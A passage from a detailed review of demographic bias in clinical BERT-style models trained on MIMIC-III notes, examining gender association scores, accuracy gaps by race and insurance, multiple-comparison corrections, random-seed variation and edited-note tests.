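They answer it with the example of hypertension, which is about equally common in men and women in the United States. The data in their appendix support the case more strongly than their own argument does. The appendix lists essential hypertension (high blood pressure without another known cause) in 42.4% of men's records and 40.0% of women's, but these columns appear to be swapped. Men account for 56.07% of the records, so the printed figures would give an overall rate of 41.4%, while swapping them gives the stated 41.07%. The same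 check indicates a swap for coronary disease, where the printed labels would make women the more affected group.

With the columns corrected, hypertension is slightly more common in women's records than in men's. Men are the majority of hypertension patients only because they are the majority of all patients. A hypertension diagnosis should therefore make a female word very slightly more probable, but in baseline clinical BERT it multiplied that probability by 0.67, a drop that base rates can't explain.

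Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2022), in *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, similarly call a gender association "accurate" if it matches the medical literature and "conflicting" if it doesn't. They tested public Clinical BERT and BioWordVec, an older type of model that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. They used pairs such as "he" and "she" to calculate a direction that represents gender in each model. They then measured how closely the numbers for 221 mental disorders, 15 sexually transmitted diseases and 639 personality traits lined up with that direction, where zero would mean no gender association.

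Average scores for public Clinical BERT were low, at 0.03 or 0.04 in all three categories, and BioWordVec reached 0.08 for mental disorders. But the averages ignore which gender an illness leaned towards, and some associations did not match how common the illnesses are in each gender. Depression leaned towards men in both models, although doctors diagnose it more often in women. Antisocial personality disorder leaned towards women, although it is more common in men. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder also leaned towards women, despite roughly equal rates. The paper's discussion section describes depression as closer to women, which contradicts its scores.

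The depression result weakly supports the shift towards men for mental illness in baseline clinical BERT. Sogancioglu and colleagues didn't test BERT or BioBERT, the models from which public Clinical BERT was built, so they can't show that the hospital notes caused the association. Their method also relies on the angle between vectors. When Kurita and colleagues tried a related method on BERT, it detected none of five biases known from tests on people, while the log-probability method detected all five.

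A follow-up by Sogancioglu and Kaya (2022), *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction*, comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. It found that words for depression leaned slightly towards women in general BERT (0.02) and towards men in public Clinical BERT (0.04). But they leaned even more towards men in BioWordVec (0.09), which the paper describes as trained on PubMed. Some versions of public Clinical BERT were also trained on PubMed papers before the hospital notes, so those papers could have caused part of the change.

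Sogancioglu and Kaya also trained classifiers to recognise depression in MIMIC-III notes, using each model's embeddings. When they swapped only the gendered pronouns in 312 test notes, between 10 and 30 predictions changed, depending on the model and classifier. A model's bias score did not predict how strongly gender affected its classifier, so the scores in the eight-topic table cannot be used to estimate how unfair a diagnostic system would be.

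### Why this is not a result about race

None of these before-and-after figures involves a race word, and the hospital-or-prison example came only from SciBERT, so the two experiments can't show whether training on MIMIC-III changed the model's racial bias.

The missing race result can't be inferred from the gender result either. The majority explanation, that training pushes a model towards the larger group in the notes, already fails for mental illness. The score should also cancel out a general excess of white patients, just as it should cancel out a general excess of men. So the large majority of white patients in MIMIC-III is not a good reason to expect baseline clinical BERT to associate every illness with them.

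Gender and race words are also used differently in notes. Clinicians constantly refer to a patient's gender, through pronouns and phrases like "82 yo man", so the model has many examples to learn from. They can leave out race. "White" and "black" also have other uses, as in "white blood cells" or "black stools". In "45 yo ___ man with diabetes", the missing word could just as naturally be "obese" or "homeless" as a race word, and the probabilities for race words might be so low that small changes produce large scores.

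These difficulties don't rule out a race version. Kurita and colleagues applied their score to "black" and "white" and found a significant difference in how general BERT associated the two words with pleasant and unpleasant words. Soetan compared log probabilities across racial groups in public Clinical BERT, but only tested the model after its training on the notes.

*CLIMB* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) gave generative models a diagnosis and measured the probability of popular first names from four ethnic groups. It compared several general models with medically adapted versions, some of which showed larger differences between demographic groups. However, the adapted versions had learned from medical papers, case reports and instruction data, not MIMIC-III notes. Names would also be a poor choice for a MIMIC-III test because the curators removed them from the notes, so further pretraining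 gives a model little chance to connect a name with an illness.

A more direct test would put race words into sentences about the same eight topics and score both SciBERT and baseline clinical BERT on each.

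## Accuracy gaps between patient groups

To learn whether a model makes more mistakes about one group of patients than another, researchers have to train it on a medical task and compare its errors between groups. Word probabilities can't show this. Zhang and colleagues tested baseline clinical BERT this way on 57 tasks and found many significant gaps between patients with different insurance, but far fewer between racial groups. Most of the gaps between Black and white patients in the share of true cases the model identified disappeared after a standard statistical correction.

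### Three measures of a gap

Each task is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart failure. The system flags the patients it takes to be cases. Comparing the flags with the labels gives four counts for each group: true positives (TP, cases it flags), false negatives (FN, cases it misses), false positives (FP, non-cases it flags) and true negatives (TN, non-cases it leaves alone). For two groups with N₁ and N₂ patients, the gaps are

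recall gap = TP₁/(TP₁ + FN₁) − TP₂/(TP₂ + FN₂)

parity gap = (TP₁ + FP₁)/N₁ − (TP₂ + FP₂)/N₂

specificity gap = TN₁/(TN₁ + FP₁) − TN₂/(TN₂ + FP₂)

Here is an invented example for heart failure:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged (TP) | 160 | 24 |
| Cases missed (FN) | 40 | 16 |
| Non-cases flagged (FP) | 80 | 16 |
| Non-cases not flagged (TN) | 720 | 144 |
| All patients (N) | 1,000 | 200 |

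The system finds 160 of 200 cases in group 1 (80%) and 24 of 40 in group 2 (60%), so the recall gap is 20 percentage points. It flags 24% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, a parity gap of 4 points. It leaves 90% of non-cases unflagged in both groups, so there is no specificity gap. A study that reported only specificity would make this system look fair, although it misses 40% of the cases in group 2 and 20% in group 1.

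The parity gap does not measure whether the flags are correct. If an illness is twice as common in one group, a perfect system will flag patients in that group at twice the rate. Zhang and colleagues include the measure because other fields use it, but warn that reducing the gap could create more bias elsewhere.

They put recall first because they expect hospitals to use such models mostly for diagnosis, where missing an illness is usually worse than a false alarm. They also argue that a useless classifier that never flags anyone would have no specificity gap, but it would have no recall gap either, since it would miss every case in every group. This argument also assumes that positive cases are the minority, yet in six broad tasks, such as whether the patient has any chronic illness, between 71% and 93% of the records are positive. The case for recall therefore depends on the harm of a missed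 diagnosis.

### Comparing more than two groups

For race and insurance, Zhang and colleagues compare each group with the group furthest from it. They call this the most aggressive definition and chose it to be cautious.

Suppose a model's recall is 80% for white patients, 74% for Black patients, 70% for Hispanic patients, 82% for Asian patients and 60% for patients whose recorded race is "Other". The group whose recall is furthest from that of Black patients is "Other", at 14 points lower. The rule would therefore give a 14-point gap in favour of Black patients, even though the model finds a smaller share of their cases than it does for white or Asian patients.

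The row "Black vs. Other" compares Black patients with the group furthest from them in each task, which may differ between tasks, so the published results contain no direct comparison of Black and white patients. "Other" is also the name of a race category in the table, so one row reads "'Other' vs. Other". Zhang and colleagues describe this category as a mixed group that arises from poorly labelled data.

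The rule also tends to pick out chance findings, because small groups have the least certain recall estimates and so are the most likely to be furthest from the rest by luck.

### The 57 tasks

One of the 57 tasks is to predict death in hospital from notes from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The other 56 concern diagnoses. They cover 25 conditions, including pneumonia, shock and chronic kidney disease, and three broader questions: whether the patient has any of the acute conditions, any of the chronic ones, or any at all. The team posed each of these 28 questions twice, once with all the selected notes, including the discharge summary, and once with only the first suitable note. None of the tasks is about which treatment a patient should receive.

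Predicting a diagnosis from all of a patient's notes is easier than predicting it from the first note, partly because the full set can include a discharge summary, which often names the diagnosis. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases above non-cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For stroke and related conditions, the AUC was 0.94 with all notes and 0.84 with the first note. For "other lower respiratory disease", the first-note AUC was only 0.56, which is so close to chance that a gap between patient groups means little.

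The procedure was the same for every task:

1. Split each long note into overlapping pieces of 512 word pieces, the most BERT can take.
2. Run each piece through the frozen model and keep its numerical summary from the last four layers.
3. Add the patient's age and three scores of illness severity on admission.
4. Train a small network to turn these numbers into a probability for each piece.
5. Combine the probabilities into one for the whole record.
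6. Flag the patient if the result is above a cutoff.

The formula for step 5 is

P = (P_max + P_mean × n/c) / (1 + n/c)

where n is the number of pieces, P_max and P_mean are their highest and average probabilities, and c is a constant that the team tuned for each task. The more pieces there are, the more the average counts. If the highest probability is 0.9 and the average is 0.3, a record with n equal to c scores 0.6, but one with five times as many pieces scores 0.4. If clinicians write longer notes about one group, this step alone could create a gap in recall. The study doesn't report note lengths by race, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

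The cutoff in step 6 matters more. For each task, the team chose the cutoff that best balanced finding cases against avoiding false alarms, and applied it to all groups. If an illness is more common in one group, the model tends to give that group higher probabilities, so more of its members pass the shared cutoff. This raises recall and lowers specificity for that group, even if the model ranks patients equally well in every group.

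### Insurance gaps and racial gaps

Zhang and colleagues redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times and counted a gap as significant if its 95% interval excluded zero. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 57, with a significant gap, and the percentage of those gaps in which the named group had the higher rate.

| Group | Recall | Recall, after correction | Parity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
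| Men | 13 (62%) | 6 (30%) | 25 (36%) | 20 (80%) |
| English speakers | 7 (29%) | 1 (100%) | 17 (12%) | 9 (89%) |
| White | 4 (75%) | 0 | 22 (82%) | 12 (17%) |
| Black | 5 (20%) | 2 (0%) | 18 (72%) | 11 (18%) |
| Hispanic | 7 (0%) | 7 (0%) | 18 (0%) | 20 (100%) |
| Asian | 8 (62%) | 6 (50%) | 7 (100%) | 8 (50%) |
| "Other" race | 10 (0%) | 10 (0%) | 8 (0%) | 9 (100%) |
| Medicare | 33 (85%) | 35 (83%) | 51 (92%) | 48 (6%) |
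| Private insurance | 15 (7%) | 12 (8%) | 41 (2%) | 40 (98%) |
| Medicaid | 20 (20%) | 19 (16%) | 31 (19%) | 30 (83%) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gaps often favour the majority group. For gender, only eight of the 13 significant recall gaps favour men. They acknowledge that language is an exception, with five of the seven significant gaps favouring patients who don't speak English.

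Insurance groups had by far the most gaps. Patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, had a significant recall gap in 33 tasks, and 28 of those gaps favoured them. Black patients had a significant gap in five tasks, one of which favoured them.

The Medicare row looks like the effect of a shared cutoff. The model flags Medicare patients more often, finds more of their true cases and wrongly flags more of those without the illness. This would be expected if Medicare patients are older and have more of the illnesses. Age is also an input to the small network, so the model could produce this pattern without learning anything about insurance from the notes.

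Hispanic patients have the opposite pattern, with fewer flags, lower recall and higher specificity. The results for Black patients fit less well, because the model flags them more often than the furthest group in 13 of 18 significant tasks, yet their recall is lower in four of five. The tasks with lower recall may not be the ones with more flags, but the paper's charts can't confirm this because they show individual tasks only for gender and language.

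A shared cutoff could also explain some of the gender gaps. Coronary disease appears in 38.03% of men's records and 25.80% of women's, after correcting what appear to be swapped columns in the appendix, so a shared cutoff would tend to produce higher recall for the disease in men. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that women may have more complex combinations of illnesses, which would make any single one harder to predict, but they didn't test this.

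### Age as an explanation

Newer results from the same hospital support the explanation based on age. In *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained three clinical language models, ClinicalBERT, Clinical-Longformer and GatorTron, to predict diagnosis codes from discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The collection has 331,794 summaries from 145,915 patients, so its minority groups are much larger than those in MIMIC-III. The table gives the models' recall in per cent.

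| Group | ClinicalBERT | GatorTron | Clinical-Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42.6 | 47.7 | 61.1 |
| Black | 42.6 | 47.8 | 61.6 |
| Hispanic | 39.0 | 43.3 | 57.6 |
| Asian | 36.1 | 41.3 | 55.7 |
| Medicare | 48.0 | 53.2 | 67.2 |
| Medicaid | 34.9 | 40.2 | 54.3 |
| Aged 18–29 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 36.5 |
| Aged 70–89 | 50.7 | 55.4 | 69.1 |

Recall for Black and white patients is almost identical in all three models. It is about 3 to 4 points lower for Hispanic patients than for white patients, and 5 to 7 points lower for Asian patients. Recall differs by more than 30 points between the youngest and the older patients.

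Hispanic patients in this collection have a median age of 51 or 52, depending on gender, compared with 63 for white patients. Comparing patients with the same insurance removes part of this age difference. Among Medicare patients, GatorTron's recall was 53.3% for white and Hispanic patients, 52.6% for Black patients and 54.7% for Asian patients. Among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, recall was 40.9% for white and Black patients, 40.5% for Hispanic patients and 34.8% for Asian patients. Among patients with other insurance, a gap of 4.5 points remained between white and Hispanic patients. Jones and colleagues didn't compare racial groups at the same age, which would be a better test.

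Jones and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between Clinical-Longformer's recall for a patient group and how far the group's typical diagnoses differed from those of all patients (r = −0.79, p < 0.001). Accuracy gaps are commonly attributed to a group's small share of the training data, but they found no significant correlation between that share and recall (r = 0.22, p = 0.40). Patients aged 90 and over, for example, are only 3.3% of the collection, yet recall for them was among the highest of any age group. Adding more records from a small group may therefore help less than the group's size suggests, if its illnesses remain unusual in the data as a whole.

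The same study shows how much the choice of measure matters. Patients aged 18 to 29 had the lowest recall but the highest accuracy, because the study counted a prediction as accurate only if it got a patient's whole list of codes exactly right, which is easier when the list is short.

### Correcting for 57 comparisons

At the usual 5% threshold, comparing two groups on 57 tasks would produce about three significant gaps by chance even if the groups did not differ. Choosing whichever of several groups is furthest away for the comparison makes false findings more likely. The tasks also overlap. Heart failure in the same patients is counted in two tasks, so one chance result can appear in both. The four recall gaps for white patients and five for Black patients are not far from what chance alone could produce.

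Zhang and colleagues checked this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among all results declared significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with rank. With 57 tests and a 5% target, the limit is 0.05/57, or about 0.0009, for the smallest p-value, twice that for the second, and so on. The procedure finds the largest p-value within its limit and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. The limit is fairly lenient for results ranked after dozens of strong ones, but if there are only a few borderline results, none may pass.

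After correction, the number of recall gaps fell from five to two for Black patients, from four to none for white patients and from 13 to six for gender. All seven recall gaps for Hispanic patients and all ten for the "Other" category remained. According to an appendix, most of the gaps remain, which is true when parity and specificity are included. For Black patients, for example, parity gaps fell only from 18 to 14 and specificity gaps from 11 to nine.

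The corrected table also contains errors. This kind of correction can't add significant findings, yet the number of significant recall gaps for Medicare rose from 33 to 35, and specificity gaps for private insurance rose from 40 to 44. The two tables therefore can't come from the same test at the same threshold. The corrected row for gender is inconsistent too. It gives a figure of 30% of six tasks, which isn't a whole number, and it implies that the number of parity gaps favouring men rose from nine of 25 to about 15 of 23.

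These errors hardly affect the insurance results because there are so many insurance gaps, but for Black patients the difference between five recall gaps and two is small enough that a corrected analysis could change the result.

### Random seeds and small groups

Redrawing the test patients shows how much a result depends on who was in the test set, but not how much it depends on the training run. Training software uses random numbers to set the network's initial values and the order in which the network processes the records. A number called the seed determines these random numbers, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different models.

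Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, measured accuracy gaps between patient groups in MIMIC-III. They prepared the data as Zhang and colleagues did, but used a different clinical BERT model and a simpler classifier. For death in hospital and each of the 25 conditions, they trained classifiers with 1,000 pairs of random seeds, in which one seed set the initial values and the other set the order of the records. They then compared the AUC for each group with the AUC for all patients.

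The gaps varied considerably with the choice of seeds. For shock, the comparison covered seed pairs with an AUC within 0.01 of the best on the validation data, the records set aside for choosing between models. A developer would have had little reason to prefer one of these models to another. Yet on the test patients, the AUC for a group ranged from about 0.10 below the overall figure to about 0.05 above it, depending on the group and the seeds. For death in hospital, the range was narrower, at about 0.04 either way. The AUC varied most for the minority groups.

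The number of patients in each group explains much of this. The table gives each group's size in the test data and the number of cases expected if every group had the overall rates of 13% for death and 7% for shock.

| Group | Patients, death task | Expected deaths | Patients, diagnosis tasks | Expected cases of shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,860 | 242 | 3,552 | 249 |
| Black | 226 | 29 | 451 | 32 |
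| Hispanic | 84 | 11 | 159 | 11 |
| Asian | 49 | 6 | 95 | 7 |

With seven cases of shock among Asian patients, detecting one more or one fewer changes recall by 14 points. If the true recall for Black patients is 70%, an estimate from 32 cases has a margin of error of about 16 points, compared with 6 for white patients. A real difference of 10 points between Black and white patients would therefore usually not be statistically significant. The small number of significant recall gaps for Black patients is weak evidence for either bias or equal performance.

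Amir and colleagues confirmed the effect of group size by repeating the test with every group reduced to the size of the smallest. The results for men, women and white patients then varied about as much as those for minority groups.

They also tried to choose fairer models by using three different rules to pick seeds with small gaps on the validation data. This didn't work because, in most tasks, a seed's validation gaps had little or no correlation with its test gaps. They found no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Avoiding seeds with poor overall results tended to shrink the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups.

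Amir and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained on MIMIC-III are often biased, but that changing only the random seed strongly affects how biased they appear. They attribute a large part of this variation to small samples and advise researchers to account for both the seed and sample size. They also describe the small number of minority patients as an inherent limitation of using MIMIC-III to evaluate fairness.

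In an appendix, Amir and colleagues apply this to Zhang and colleagues' counts, repeating the death task and the 28 first-note tasks with 100 seeds each. On average, 3.8 of the 29 tasks had a significant recall gap for Black patients (standard deviation 1.5), and 38% of those gaps favoured them. The average was 2.5 for white patients and 3.0 for gender. For Medicare patients it was 15.0 (standard deviation 2.0), with 94% of the gaps in their favour. The gaps for Hispanic patients (5.1 on average, 8% in their favour) and for the "Other" category (10.0, 6%) were also fairly consistent. Amir and colleagues describe the counts as roughly half of the original ones, as expected with half as many tasks. This is true for insurance, but the count for gender is less than a quarter of the original, and the count for "Other" is unchanged.

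Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced similar variation to the order of the training records. They used census data and photographs of celebrities, not medical records. Fairness scores barely moved over 50 runs when they changed only the model's initial weights. Changing only the order made the scores vary about as much as changing both. Predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable, and the last few updates before training stopped had the most influence. By choosing the order for a single pass through the data, they could widen or narrow the gap between groups with little effect on overall performance. A good fairness score from one training run could therefore easily be luck, and a developer could also produce one deliberately.

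### Which stage of training caused the gaps

Zhang and colleagues didn't run SciBERT, the model before further pretraining on MIMIC-III notes, on the 57 tasks. Even the consistent gaps therefore can't be attributed to that pretraining, since SciBERT might have produced the same gaps, larger ones or smaller ones. They compared the model before and after the pretraining only on gendered words.

Freezing the model leaves several other possible causes. The small network learned from the hospital's records, and it had the patient's age and severity scores as well as the text. The study doesn't include a version with only the age and scores, which would have shown how much of the Medicare gap appears without a language model. Zhang and colleagues list imbalanced data, poor data quality and social bias in the health system as possible sources, and say they did not try to separate them. They suggest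 lower use of health care as a possible reason for the lower recall among Black and Hispanic patients.

### Billing codes as labels

The answers for all 56 diagnosis tasks come from the hospital's billing codes, and Zhang and colleagues list possible errors and biases in those codes as a limitation. Death in hospital is the only one of the 57 outcomes that doesn't depend on a diagnosis code.

Errors in the codes can hide a gap. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black patients have heart failure, and the codes record it for 95 of the white patients and 80 of the Black patients. The system flags 76 of the 95 and 64 of the 80, so recall measured against the codes is 80% in both groups. But if the system also misses all the patients the codes leave out, it has found 76% of the white patients with heart failure and 64% of the Black patients.

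The codes can also make a model look less accurate than it is. If the model correctly flags heart failure that doctors overlooked in a Black patient, the flag counts as a false alarm because the diagnosis is missing from the codes. The model's measured specificity for Black patients then falls because it caught cases the doctors missed.

Jones and colleagues found that the average number of diagnosis codes in the MIMIC-IV data varied between groups: 5.62 for white women, 5.82 for Black women, 5.08 for Hispanic women and 3.92 for Asian women. Asian women are younger on average than white women and may have fewer illnesses. Their doctors may also have recorded fewer of the illnesses they had, and it's impossible to tell these explanations apart from the codes alone. Insurance could also matter, because the codes exist to support payment and insurers may reward thorough coding differently. If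 so, some of the gaps between Medicare and other patients would come from billing practice.

To measure this error, clinicians would have to review a sample of records from each group, without seeing the codes, and decide who had the illness. They would still miss illnesses that left no evidence in the records.

### Seizures recorded by specialists

In their epilepsy study, *Disparities in seizure outcomes revealed by large language models*, Xie, Ojemann and colleagues (2023) had people read the notes instead of relying on billing codes. They used a model that determines from a clinic note whether the patient has been seizure-free since the last visit or over the past year, whichever is shorter. They first tested the model for bias, then used it to compare how patients in different groups were doing.

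The model was the BioBERT-based version of public Clinical BERT, so it had learned from MIMIC-III notes before its task training. According to *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers* (Ojemann, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the team trained it on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. Three people labelled each note, and the majority answer counted. For the final system, the team trained the model five times with different seeds and used the most common answer, which reduces the influence of any single run.

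Xie and colleagues found no differences in accuracy by race, ethnicity, sex, income or insurance. A related conference abstract, *Disparities and Algorithm Bias in Natural Language Processing of Epilepsy Outcomes* (Xie, Gallagher and colleagues, 2023), also compared false negative rates, the share of true cases that the model missed (one minus recall), and found no significant differences. Xie and colleagues (2024) reported "little evidence" of bias in the journal version, after reporting "no evidence" in the earlier version.

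The softer wording is more appropriate because there were few labelled notes. The team kept 300 specialist notes for testing, and the model was 84% accurate on them. If the comparison used those notes and 60 of them were about Black patients, an accuracy gap of less than about 10 percentage points would usually not be statistically significant.

Seizure outcomes did differ between patient groups. Across 84,675 visits by 25,612 patients, the odds of recent seizures were 1.33 times as high for women as for men, 1.53 times as high for patients with public insurance as for the comparison group, and at least 1.22 times as high for people from lower-income areas. Black patients had worse outcomes than white patients before adjustment for the other factors, but almost no difference remained afterward (odds ratio 1.03, p = 0.66). Race may still have affected their health, since it can affect income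 and insurance.

A parity gap can reflect a real difference in health. A model with equal recall and specificity in every group would still flag a larger share of the publicly insured patients, because seizures were more common among them. Removing that gap would hide the difference. When Ojemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with Llama 2, a general-purpose generative model, they reproduced 10 of the 11 significant findings, and the only disagreements concerned women. The differences in outcome are therefore unlikely to be specific to one model.

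The epilepsy result doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' findings. Deciding whether a note reports a seizure mostly requires reading what the doctor wrote. Predicting a diagnosis from the first nursing note involves guessing, so age, illness rates and other patterns can influence the answer more.

Studies that find little bias are rare, possibly because they are harder to publish. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 22 of 24 studies found bias and warns that negative results may be missing. The paper may also overstate how consistently studies find bias, because it reports racial or ethnic bias in 10 of 11 studies, but its summary table describes two of those 11 as finding no significant bias.

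The epilepsy model was 84% accurate on notes by epilepsy specialists, 67% on notes by other neurologists and 52% on notes by doctors outside neurology. Patients who rarely see a specialist would therefore get less reliable results, whatever their race. If access to specialists differs by race or income, a model that is equally accurate for all groups within an epilepsy centre could still be less accurate for some of them across a whole health system.

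## Models with different pretraining and the same task training

To find which of the three stages of training introduced a bias, a researcher would change one stage, keep the other two fixed and see whether the bias changes.

For MIMIC-III, the full experiment could begin with two models, such as BERT and SciBERT, each with and without further pretraining on the notes. The researcher would then train each of these four versions separately on two sets of labels, perhaps the hospital's billing codes and a set that clinicians had corrected, to produce eight kinds of model. Random variation in training also affects bias, so each kind would need several random seeds. Five seeds would give 40 models. Every model would process the same test notes with only the race word changed.

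If "black" lowered the predicted risk of heart failure in every model that started from SciBERT and in none that started from BERT, the likely source would be the scientific papers used to pretrain SciBERT. If the effect appeared only in models further pretrained on the notes, or only in models trained with the billing codes, the likely source would be that data. All eight combinations matter because the stages can interact. For example, training on the notes might strengthen an association that SciBERT already has but have no effect on BERT.

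No one appears to have published the whole experiment, but several studies cover parts of it. Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (*What Do You See in this Patient?*, 2021) gave three medical models with different pretraining the same task training. Steed, Panda and colleagues (*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, 2022) varied both the pretraining and the task data, though not with medical text.

The remaining studies used no task training. Robinson (2021) tested existing models in *Assessing gender bias in medical and scientific masked language models with StereoSet*, as did Gray and Wu (2025) in *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared models with word counts from the models' training text. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained nine new models on three collections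 of text.

| Comparison | Pretraining | Further pretraining on clinical notes | Task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (gender scores) | Same | Varied | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Varied | Varied | None |
| Van Aken and colleagues | Varied | Only in CORe | Same |
| Robinson | Varied | Varied | None |
| Gray and Wu | Varied | None | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Varied | None | None |
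| Maslenkova and colleagues | Varied | None | None |
| Steed and colleagues | Varied | None | Varied |

### Three models and one set of patients

Van Aken and colleagues compared BioBERT, PubMedBERT and CORe, which all share BERT's architecture. CORe is BioBERT further trained to predict patient outcomes from clinical notes, Wikipedia articles and case studies. According to Robinson, the clinical notes include notes from MIMIC-III.

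All three models then had the same task training. The data came from 48,745 MIMIC-III admission notes, with labels for the diagnoses at discharge and for death in hospital. For the 9,829 notes in the test set, van Aken and colleagues ran an edited-note test, in which a model processes the same note several times with only a demographic word changed:

1. Collect the phrases that the training notes use for a patient's age, gender or ethnicity, which usually come near the beginning.
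2. Make a version of every test note for each group by changing such a phrase, adding one, or leaving it alone if it already fits. For gender, change the pronouns too.
3. Average the model's predicted probabilities over all the notes in each version.
4. Compare the averages.

The test does not check whether the predictions were correct. The researchers argue that a recorded outcome shows only one course a patient's care could have taken and may reflect biased treatment. Editing the notes also avoids the main problem with comparing accuracy between real patient groups, which differ in age and illness as well as race.

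### Predicted deaths

The table gives the average predicted probability of death for each version of the notes.

| Model | No ethnicity stated | White | African American | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| CORe | 0.243 | 0.235 | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.238 |
| PubMedBERT | 0.333 | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.331 | 0.330 |

Stating any of the four ethnicities lowered the predicted risk in all three models. The drop for white patients was as large as the drop for African Americans in PubMedBERT and twice as large in CORe, so the lower predictions are not in themselves a bias against minority patients. Clinicians state ethnicity only occasionally, and the models may have learned something about the kind of note in which they do.

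Comparing the groups with each other is more informative, and the results differ by model. Changing "white" to "African American" made no difference in PubMedBERT, raised the predicted risk by 0.004 in CORe and lowered it by 0.003 in BioBERT. The paper describes white and African American patients as having the lowest predicted risk, but in CORe the African American version has the highest of the four.

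These shifts are very small, as a change of 0.004 means four more or fewer predicted deaths per 1,000 patients. The models differ from each other far more, with an average predicted risk of death for the unlabelled notes of 0.333 for PubMedBERT and 0.120 for BioBERT. About 11.5% of adult admissions in MIMIC-III ended in death, so PubMedBERT's average is nearly three times the actual rate, and a hospital would have to correct its probabilities before use.

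An average can also hide large changes for a few patients. A mean shift of 0.004 could come from a change of 0.004 in every note, or from a change of 0.40 in about 98 of the 9,829 notes and none in the rest. The second case would be much more worrying. The paper reports only averages, with no significance tests. With so many pairs of notes, a shift of 0.004 might well be statistically significant, so the spread of changes across patients would be more useful than a p-value.

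### Predicted diagnoses

Pretraining made a clearer difference to the predicted diagnoses. For each illness, van Aken and colleagues took the average probability for one version of the notes and subtracted the average for the other versions. If the probability of hypertension averaged 0.42 for the "African American" version and 0.40 for the others, the value would be +0.02.

PubMedBERT's predictions changed the most with ethnicity. It gave higher probabilities of hypertension and drug abuse when the note said "African American", and of unspecified anaemia when it said "Hispanic". It predicted chronic kidney disease more often when the note mentioned no ethnicity. The predictions of CORe and BioBERT changed less overall, but "African American" lowered them for many diagnoses, especially in CORe. If doctors relied on these systems for African American patients, CORe could lead them to overlook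 illnesses, and PubMedBERT could lead them to suspect drug abuse too readily.

The models learned from the same labels, so the labels alone can't explain why the models differ, but they could still be the source of an association in one of them. The frequency of many diagnoses in the training records varies strongly with ethnicity, and PubMedBERT reproduced more of that variation than CORe and BioBERT did. PubMedBERT may have learned the link between African Americans and drug abuse from the hospital's labels, and its pretraining may only have made it quicker to learn the link. The study shows that pretraining can matter when the task data are fixed, but not that the pretraining text contained the bias. Testing each model before its task training would help to show whether the link came from the pretraining text or the labels.

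BioBERT gave lower predictions for African American patients even though it had no training on hospital notes before its task training, so this pattern can arise without further pretraining on MIMIC-III. PubMedBERT was trained on the same labels and didn't show the pattern, which suggests that the labels alone are not enough to produce it. BioBERT and CORe both descend from BERT, which learned from Wikipedia and books, and PubMedBERT does not. The general text could therefore be responsible, though this is a guess. Running the same test on BERT itself would be a simple check.

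CORe and BioBERT are also the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for race words with the task training held constant. The lower predictions were more marked in CORe, which was pretrained on clinical notes. But CORe's extra pretraining also included encyclopaedia articles and case studies, and it trained the model to predict outcomes from these texts instead of only filling in hidden words. Any of these changes could have strengthened the pattern.

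### Age, gender and accuracy

The effect of pretraining is easiest to see with age. BioBERT's predicted risk of death hardly changed as the stated age rose, until it passed 90. PubMedBERT's predicted risk rose a little after 60 and more steeply after 90. CORe's closely followed the death rates in the training records, including many of their irregular peaks and dips. Age is a risk factor for death, so BioBERT's nearly constant prediction up to 90 is a weakness.

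All three models predicted a lower risk of death when the note described the patient as transgender. In PubMedBERT, the average predicted risk was 0.326, compared with 0.335 for women and 0.333 for men. The training data contained only seven transgender patients, and the researchers suggest that their relatively young age explains the result. If so, the models could underestimate the risk for an older transgender patient.

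Van Aken and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model was also especially sensitive to gender and ethnicity. PubMedBERT had an AUC of 0.838 for predicting diagnoses, compared with 0.835 for CORe and 0.828 for BioBERT, and it led by similar margins for predicting deaths. The claim about sensitivity holds for diagnoses, but for deaths, stating an ethnicity changed PubMedBERT's average prediction by at most 1.2%, compared with 3.3% in the other two models. With only three models, the most accurate one would also be the most sensitive a third of the time by chance. It is more certain that a developer choosing between PubMedBERT and CORe by AUC would see almost no difference, although the two respond quite differently to a race word.

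### One training run for each model

The researchers attribute the differences between the models to pretraining, because they deliberately varied nothing else. But they report one trained version of each model, and training runs also differ by chance. Amir and colleagues showed how much accuracy gaps in MIMIC-III can vary when only the random seed changes.

Language models given the same task training also differ in fairness outside clinical text. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained more than a dozen language models to recognise toxic online comments. They measured fairness by comparing error rates for comments that mentioned religion, race or gender with those for comments that didn't. Fairness could vary more than accuracy between random seeds, and it could keep improving with more task data after accuracy had levelled off. Model size explained little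 of the variation in fairness.

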